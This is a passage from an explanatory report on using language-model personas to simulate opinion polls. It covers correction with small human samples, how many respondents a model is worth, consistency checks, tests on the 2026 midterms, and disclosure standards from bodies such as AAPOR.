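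Tan and colleagues warn that fine-tuning helped some groups more than others. After training, accuracy differed less between groups, but the average size of the errors differed more when the gap was measured relative to the worst group's error. Among combinations of age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070 but grew from 26% to 33% of the largest error. Every group with figures in this comparison improved, but the older and minority groups that had the largest errors before training mostly still had them afterwards.

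Results on later surveys are less encouraging. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on SubPOP on two Pew questions newer than the SubPOP data. On whether people live better than their parents did, the average simulated answer was off by 45%, compared with 48% for a prompt with demographics alone. On how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions, the error was 33% with SubPOP training and 31% with the demographic prompt. This evidence is limited because the test covered only two questions and a few small models, and it required answers from individuals with 25 attributes, while SubPOP trains on groups. Still, it shows that a good average score on one set of surveys doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new question.

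### Measuring the error with a small human sample

Putting the new question to some real people gives a direct measure of the model's error. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses a large number N of personas that represent the population and a small number n of people who also answer the question. The model answers for everyone, including those n people. If y is a person's real answer and ŷ the simulated one, then

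estimate = (average of ŷ over the N personas) + (average of y − ŷ over the n people)

Suppose a model answers for 100,000 personas, and 58% of its answers put the environment first. In a survey of 500 real people, 52% put the environment first, but the model predicted 57% for the same people. The model's estimate for this group is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 5 = 53%.

This estimate is unbiased however large the model's average error is. If the model overstates support by b points on average across the population, the first average is b points too high. In a random sample of people, the simulated answers are also b points too high on average, so the second average has an expected value of −b. Adding the two averages therefore cancels the error on average. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, write this as E[ŷ] + E[y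 − ŷ] = E[y].

The cancellation fails if the model's average error among the n people differs from its average error in the population. Suppose the 500 people are volunteers who favour the environment 8 points more than other people of the same age, sex and education. The correction then makes the estimate about 8 points too high, and recruiting more volunteers does not reduce this error. Wei and Zhu give a weighted version of the formula, but weights can't remove a difference between people whose measured attributes are the same. The personas must also represent the same population as the sample.

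Krsteski and colleagues point out that the model must not have trained on the n people's answers either. Otherwise it would fit those people better than everyone else, and the correction would be too small. A researcher with 1,000 human answers therefore has to divide them between fine-tuning and the correction. In a test on a national diet survey, the error was lowest when Krsteski and colleagues used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for the correction.

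The formula can be rearranged so that the estimate equals the survey's 52% plus the one-point difference between 58% for all the personas and 57% for the sampled people's personas. That difference suggests that the survey happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of people who tend to favour the environment. So the model only adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the population, and a pollster who already weights respondents by the same attributes has made part of that adjustment.

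### How much precision the correction adds

If simulated and real answers are only weakly related, adding the simulated ones at full weight makes the estimate noisier. Researchers therefore multiply every ŷ in the formula by a number λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary survey result, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. When N is very large, the estimate's variance is Var(y − λŷ)/n. This is smallest when λ = r × SD(y)/SD(ŷ), where SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. The variance is then Var(y) × (1 − r²)/n, the same as for a plain survey of n/(1 − r²) people.

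| Correlation r | 500 people are worth, with the best λ | 500 people are worth, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 | 278 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 625 |

The last column assumes that simulated and real answers have the same spread. In that case, full strength makes the estimate less precise whenever r is below one half. If the correlations in the European study described earlier held for a single question, a survey of 500 people combined with its language models' answers would be about as precise as a survey of 540 people alone. With its fitted statistical model, the equivalent would be about 620 people.

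The number of personas matters less than r. When r is 0.6, adding 500 personas makes an estimate from 500 people as precise as one from 610 people alone, and adding 5,000 personas makes it as precise as one from 743. The large file must contain whatever information the personas use. Interviews could raise r well above 0.3, but the researcher would need interviews with thousands of people who never answered the question. Census files supply only demographics, which limits the gain.

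A model that simulates a poll well can be of little use for correcting one. In the earlier comparison of invented models, model C drew answers at random from each group's true shares. Its answers correlate with individuals' answers at only 0.04, so it adds the equivalent of one person to a sample of 500. Model A gave everyone their group's majority answer. Its correlation is 0.20, so it adds the equivalent of 21 people. For a correction, researchers should use the model's expected answer for each persona instead of a random draw.

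Published gains are modest. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 outcomes in the GSS and a national health survey, with census data as the large file. Conventional statistical predictors trained on human answers made the samples as informative as samples about 7–12% larger, while language models produced smaller gains. Gains were smaller for opinions than for health outcomes, and smaller for regression coefficients than for averages. Broska, Howes and van Loon introduced the approach to sociology in 2025 as the "mixed subjects design". According to Krsteski and colleagues, earlier tests had mostly used controlled behavioural tasks instead of large surveys.

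Krsteski and colleagues tested it with 100 human answers to each of three questions: the two from Pew and one on how many calories people eat in a day. The errors in the table are percentages of the true value, averaged over the three questions.

| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | Gain in effective sample: calories | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
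| Demographics | 56% | 4% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Persona written from past answers | 51% | 5% | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's past | 35% | 3% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86% | 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The correction removed nearly all the error even for the worst method, whose calorie estimate had been 181% off. But the 100 people's answers alone would have given an unbiased estimate, and adding the best simulation only made it as precise as an estimate from 114 people. Giving the simulated answers full weight (λ = 1) made the estimates less precise for every method, reducing the effective sample size by 32–43% on average. The fine-tuned models had some of the smallest corrected errors but gained little precision, because the gain depends on how well a model predicts differences between people, not on whether its average is right.

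Correcting the overall result does not correct the results for every group. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all of a fine-tuned model's calorie answers by the same amount, the error fell for six of seven groups (for men, from 13.9% to 8.7%) but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A guarantee for women requires a separate correction based on a random sample of women.

### What a model is worth in respondents

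A simulated sample of a million looks precise but may be less accurate than a handful of people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) ask in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the margin of error becomes misleading. They take earlier questions with known human results, draw k simulated answers to each and calculate a slightly widened confidence interval. When k is small, the interval is wide and usually contains the human result. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's own answer and starts to miss the human result. The method picks the largest k at which misses remain rare and treats it as the number of human respondents the model is worth. In their example, the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%, and the interval is too narrow from about 18 answers onwards.

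*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, December 1, 2026) uses a simpler definition. A model is worth R respondents if its average squared error equals that of an estimate from R randomly chosen people. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a sample of 25 people is typically off by 10 percentage points and a sample of 100 by 5. The study asked sixteen models to estimate response percentages for 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training, they were worth 7 to 49. Most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better than it did elsewhere.

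Running several models adds almost nothing, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were as useful as 25 respondents. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

A researcher can pool a model with a survey by treating the model's percentages as R extra respondents. On average, the pooled estimate is then as accurate as a survey of n + R people. In a test on survey programmes that were not used to set the weights, pooling made a sample of 100 as accurate as one of 123. Pooling works better than the correction for small samples because it adds a fixed number of respondents rather than a percentage. With R at 23 and r at 0.3, the correction becomes better above about 230 people. But pooling gives up the guarantee, since it relies on the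 model being about as accurate on the new question as on earlier ones. Bang and colleagues found that the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's squared error, and a researcher could not tell from the pooled figure whether a question was one of them.

### Putting real answers in the prompt

Human answers to other questions can also improve a simulation. On 246 questions from weekly polls by The Economist and YouGov, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same survey to the prompt raised this to 38 respondents, and adding the results of half the survey raised it to 50. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the quirks of one pollster's sample, which would improve the match with that poll without improving the estimate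 of public opinion.

The benefit was much larger for subgroups. A researcher who knows the real overall result can add the model's simulated difference between the group and everyone:

group estimate = real overall result + (simulated group result − simulated overall result)

In an earlier example, 50% of all respondents and 56% of a group favoured a policy, but the model estimated 57% and 63%, both 7 points too high. Adding the model's 6-point gap to the real overall figure of 50% gives the correct 56% for the group. If the model had doubled the gap to 12 points, the same correction would give 62%, because it removes an error shared by everyone but not an exaggerated gap.

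Across twenty groups, using the overall result for every group was as accurate as surveying 15 people from the group, and Claude Fable 5.2 by itself was as accurate as surveying 27. Combining the two with the formula raised the equivalent number of respondents to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. So the strongest model's estimates of how groups differ contain useful information, which Ratto's tests of other models gave little reason to expect. However, several of the twenty groups were defined by party, ideology or past vote, where the differences are large and well known. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result was equivalent to 179 respondents and the model by itself to 34, though combining them was still more accurate than using the overall result alone.

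For a question that pollsters have asked recently, the old result is more informative than any of these simulations. On 44 questions repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as 286 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2's prediction was as informative as 390 when its prompt included that result. On new questions, interviews still provide most of the information. With an average of 50 interviews per question, putting every question to 50 people and pooling their answers with the model's predictions was as informative as 81 respondents, compared with 72 when half the questions were put to 100 people and the model predicted the other half from their answers.

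## Deciding whether a simulated survey can be relied on

Campaign managers and editors usually receive a simulated poll as percentages with a claim about accuracy. 6seeds, a vendor of digital-twin panels, cites 85–95% accuracy for overall results, at perhaps a tenth of the cost of traditional research. Such a figure means little unless the reader knows how accuracy was measured. If accuracy is 100 minus the average error per option, the even split in the earlier four-option example was 95% accurate, though no model was used to produce it. On the same measure, GPT-5.2 was 85.5% accurate on the questions that outside researchers wrote for Verasight, though it placed more than 40% of answers under the wrong option.

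The phrase "AI poll" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a survey in which an AI interviews real people. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes Charlotte, an AI voice that the research company Prime Radiant built to interview people by phone. A reader therefore needs to know whether people or a model gave the answers, and what the figures are for, because evidence that justifies one use may provide no support for another.

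### Four uses and the evidence they need

**Testing a questionnaire.** A model can go through a draft questionnaire hundreds of times before any person sees it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes using such runs to find ambiguous wording, broken skip patterns (such as asking people without a car about their car) and combinations of answers that leave a respondent unable to continue. A task force wrote it for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association of US pollsters.

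Using simulated respondents to find faults in a draft questionnaire needs little supporting evidence, because the simulated opinions don't have to be right and a person can check whether each reported fault is real. The main risk is that the model misses a fault. A researcher can estimate how often that happens by planting known faults in the draft. Even when the model finds no faults, it may have easily followed a sentence that would confuse a tired respondent, so the questionnaire still needs a pilot with real people.

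Researchers can also use simulation to generate hypotheses, by simulating many possible studies and running only the most promising ones with people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept this in principle but doubt that it will find many real effects. They cite work by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none.

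If 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas are true, a model with those rates would support 8 of them and 75 of the 90 false ones. About 10% of the supported ideas would be true, the same share as before the screening. The two rates are the highest for any model, so they may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, a significant result in a simulation is weak evidence that an idea is true.

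Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better. In four experiments by Manning and colleagues, also cited by Hullman and colleagues, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes involved small effects. The method's usefulness depends on how often its earlier leads held up with people, and on whether an expert's choices would have done as well. If researchers drop a good idea because of a simulation, it may never be tested, which may be a greater loss than one study wasted on a bad lead.

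**Filling gaps in human data.** Some researchers use models to supply answers that respondents skipped, or to add simulated members to a group with few respondents. *State of Synthetic Data Governance* (2026), by the research firm KS&R, rates confidence in the first use as high and in the second as moderate. The high rating is for established statistical and machine-learning methods, and doesn't necessarily apply to a prompted language model.

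The test is to hide some of the answers people gave, have the model fill them in, and compare the results with those of ordinary statistical methods. This test is less informative if people who skip a question differ from those who answer it. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risk grows when simulated answers fill in for groups that are sparse or absent in the human data. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where a substitute would save the most money.

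High accuracy on individual answers is not enough if someone then analyses how the answers relate to other facts. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using those labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The damage comes from errors that vary with the attribute under study. If Z is the attribute and ε the model's error, the bias in the regression slope is

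Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

When a survey compares two groups, the bias in the estimated gap is the difference between the groups' average errors. If a model's estimates are 3 points too high for Democrats and 3 points too low for Republicans, the errors average to zero when the groups are the same size, but the gap between the parties is off by 6 points. A correction based on a random sample of human answers removes this bias. But Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the bias well would do just as well using those answers alone.

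Replacing a poll with a simulation needs more evidence than any other use, because there are no human answers to the question that could reveal a mistake. At a minimum, users should check how accurately the same model and procedure predicted the same population's answers to many similar questions, using results published after the model's training cutoff. The simulation should also have predicted those results better than simple baselines, such as the last published poll.

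Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy on past questions does not guarantee accuracy on the next one. To treat simulated answers as interchangeable with human ones, a researcher would have to show that the training data contained none of the relevant questions and that the model's errors don't change the quantity being estimated. A researcher who could show the second would not need the simulation. Rothschild and colleagues therefore recommend including at least some human respondents.

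That standard is stricter than many decisions require. Users can still estimate the average error from a simulation's record on past questions. For instance, the estimate that Claude Fable 5.2 is worth 23 respondents implies a typical error of about 10 points on an evenly divided question. An error of that size may be small enough to distinguish a fringe opinion from a popular one, but too large to show who is ahead in a close race.

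### Checks that need little or no human data

Some simulations produce contradictory answers, and a user can check for this before paying for interviews. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and applies them to nine models. The models rated how much various claims could harm particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

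The average opinion of a population has to lie between the averages of the groups that make it up. In the paper's example, a model puts one group at 2 on a six-point scale, the other at 4, and the whole population at 5. If q is the first group's share of the population, then

2q + 4(1 − q) = 5

which gives q = −0.5. The first group would have to make up minus 50% of the population and the second 150%, so the three figures can't all describe the same people.

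A stricter version of the check requires the same q for every claim on a topic. Suppose that on each of two claims, one group is at 2 and the other at 4, and the overall average is 3.0 on the first claim and 2.2 on the second. Each average is possible by itself, but the first implies that half the population belongs to the lower group, and the second implies that 90% does.

Neumann and colleagues report results for 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion. It was plausible that the average lay between the two groups on at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations, and on at least 90% of claims in only two. The basic check can be too harsh when simulated men and women give nearly the same ratings, because a tiny random difference pushes the average outside their range. The stricter version allows for random variation, but only 19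 of the 96 combinations passed it.

The second check compares the simulated differences between groups with what is already known. Men and women should agree that a claim such as "A circle is round" is harmless, but earlier surveys suggest they should differ on claims about abortion. The table shows the women's average rating minus the men's for five of the nine models. An asterisk marks a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

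| Model | Abortion claims (gap expected) | Obvious claims (no gap expected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 3.42* | 0.45* |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43* | 0.12* |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11* |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.03 |

None of the nine models met both expectations, and none passed the full assessment. GPT-4.1 failed because of a gap of 0.12 points on the obvious claims, which would hardly affect a poll. GPT-3.5 met the expectation on abortion, but its gap was an implausible 3.42 points out of a possible five. The check therefore needs a maximum gap as well as a direction, and a small human survey can help set that maximum. Fine-tuning or adding human examples to the prompt generally brought the group differences closer to expectations, but did little to improve logical consistency.

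When a poll combines the answers of personas, the overall result automatically lies between the groups' results, so a user has to ask the same model separately for the average adult's answer to apply the first check. A user can also look for impossible answers, such as Rothschild and colleagues' example of a 65-year-old woman who takes birth control. A simulation that passes all these checks is coherent but may still be wrong. For example, a simulation that put two groups at 2 and 4 and the average at 3 would pass the first check even if the real groups were at 4 and 5.

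### Two tests on the 2026 midterms

Elections are a harder test for simulated polls because the result doesn't exist when the model makes its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, November 18, 2026) tested a simulation on 14 competitive US Senate races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

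The table gives errors in the margin between the two main parties, measured against preliminary returns. The last row is calculated from the first two and gives the error that would remain if each method's average lean were removed.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root mean square) error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
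| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Typical error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

An 8.3-point error in the margin is about four points in each candidate's share. The polls did better on every measure, but the difference is modest. A national swing moves all the races together, so 14 races provide less evidence than 14 independent tests. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's larger Republican lean. Some of that lean may come from matching the personas to 2024, a better year for Republicans, rather than from GPT-6-sol.

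The simulation matched the direction of most group differences in the CNN Voter Poll (a correlation of 0.79) but understated their size. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weak party ties or no recent vote, so their personas gave the model less information for predicting their answers.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result, but freezing the forecasts prevented anyone from adjusting them to fit the outcome. The company tested a simulation it had built itself, and a commercial product might do better or worse. Independent evidence on commercial products is scarce. According to NAXION's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, vendors rarely offer them for outside assessment, so most evaluators build their own synthetic respondents from a general-purpose model.

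Another midterm simulation leaned the other way. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave personas biographies, memories of important events and, for some, recent news, then simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives. The Democrats led by 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail had moved the result towards the polling average, but overshot it by 10 points in the Democrats' favour. Although the two studies covered different contests and used different benchmarks, a user can't assume that simulated polls all lean the same way and correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

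### How much the researcher's choices matter

Anyone running a simulation has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and a set of attributes, and several choices are usually defensible. To measure how far such choices can change a result, Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of settings. The people had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. One combination gave 0.24, close to the real value, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

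With only 85 people, chance explains part of that spread, and the human correlation is uncertain. Cummins's second study provides stronger evidence. He repeated the third test from the GPT-3 study, which compared how strongly pairs of answers were related among real and simulated people. He used 500 ANES respondents and 66 combinations of settings. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns was 0.72 in the original GPT-3 data. In the new runs it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and 13 combinations produced no usable result. A researcher who published only one run could therefore report either a strong match or a failure, depending on the settings.

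Settings that worked well in one study cannot be relied on in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a full profile was the best combination in the second study, but in the first it was worse than about three-quarters of the combinations at estimating the correlation.

Cummins recommends that researchers register the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, and report results for all plausible settings. He also recommends choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on the rest. When he tried this with the 85 people, the best settings matched the human correlation of 0.17 in the first half, but gave −0.02 in the second half, where the human correlation was 0.36. With the 500 ANES respondents, agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Choosing settings reliably therefore seems to take hundreds of human respondents.

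The freedom to choose is more dangerous when someone wants a particular answer. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) warn of "results shopping" in political parties, where a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. People can do this with human polls too, but each poll costs thousands of dollars, while another simulation costs very little.

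### Forecasts, measurements and legitimate use

Researchers who agree about the errors still disagree about whether simulated polls are legitimate. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes forecasts from measurements. A forecast concerns something that will later have a definite value, such as a count of ballots, and a forecaster may use any method that works, even one that involves talking to nobody. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, citing Vivalt's October 2026 finding that they predicted the results of newly published randomised trials surprisingly well. A measurement must be tied to something that exists now, and Recht sees no good reason to think simulated people provide that tie.

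On this view, a simulated Senate poll is a legitimate forecast that did slightly worse than its rivals. A simulated poll on a carbon tax is harder to defend, because there will be no later count to check it against. Recht notes that pollsters also rely on models, since they adjust for people who don't respond. But a poll's raw answers change when people change their minds, while a model's answers change only when somebody updates the model or puts new information in the prompt.

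Pew Research Center studies simulated respondents but does not report their answers as public opinion. Kennedy gives a reason of principle, that polls should give people a voice, and a practical one, that polls tell leaders about hardships they might otherwise miss. Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), worries that if politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and repeat it to the public, the artificial version may start to shape real opinion. More accurate simulations would reduce Kennedy's practical concern but would not fully answer Stromer-Galley's.

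Defenders of simulated surveys often make modest claims. Researchers writing for Harvard's Ash Center, who had tested GPT-3.5, said that AI would often anticipate answers "at least as well as a human political expert", which is easier than matching a poll. The polling company Ipsos acknowledges in *Marginal Moments* that its AI personas "cannot fully replicate the complexities of human experiences" and expects them to be most useful in early creative work.

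In the *Nature* essay *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) take the threat from synthetic respondents seriously but point out that survey research has adapted to new technology before. Five of the nine authors also worked on the AAPOR task force, which concluded that AI will reshape survey research without replacing it, so the two publications are not independent.

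Novelli and colleagues offer the most specific rules, though for political focus groups rather than polls. They rule out simulation at any level of risk if a party wants to see how people work out their views by talking to one another, because simulated participants tend to flatter, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If the party wants to compare versions of a message, whether simulation is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulation is tied to data on real voters. Generic personas are acceptable for low-stakes internal work. For the most serious decisions, a simulation may suggest what to test, but real people must confirm the result. The researchers give whether to enter an alliance with another party as an example of a decision too risky for simulated voters.

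The same reasoning applies to polls. A newspaper that publishes a simulated figure as public opinion can't easily undo the effect, but a campaign that uses one to cut ten slogans to three can still test those three on voters.

### What the publisher has to disclose

Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), revised in June, only human beings count as respondents, and members should not use "poll" or "survey" to describe data created by AI. If a sample mixes people and simulated respondents, the description must make clear that not all participants were human. AAPOR expects pollsters who aren't members to follow the code too, but a company outside the association can ignore it.

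The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne excludes simulated polls from its collection, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). ESOMAR, an international market research association, publishes lists of questions for buyers of synthetic data and AI services, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025). ESOMAR also sponsored an update of ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, to cover AI.

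The first four items below come from AAPOR's code. The others follow from the errors that researchers have found in simulated surveys.

- The number of people who answered, even if it is zero
- Who paid for the work and who carried it out
- How the researcher generated the responses, including the source of the personas, the weights, the exact questions and the instructions to the model
- How people checked the output, and the known limitations of the method
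- The model's exact version, settings and training cutoff, and the dates of the runs
- How many combinations of model, prompt and settings the researcher tried, the range of results, and whether the choice between them came before or after seeing human answers
- The errors on similar questions with human answers, including the worst ones, next to the errors of simple baselines
- An expected error for the overall result and each subgroup, taken from those tests and not from the number of personas
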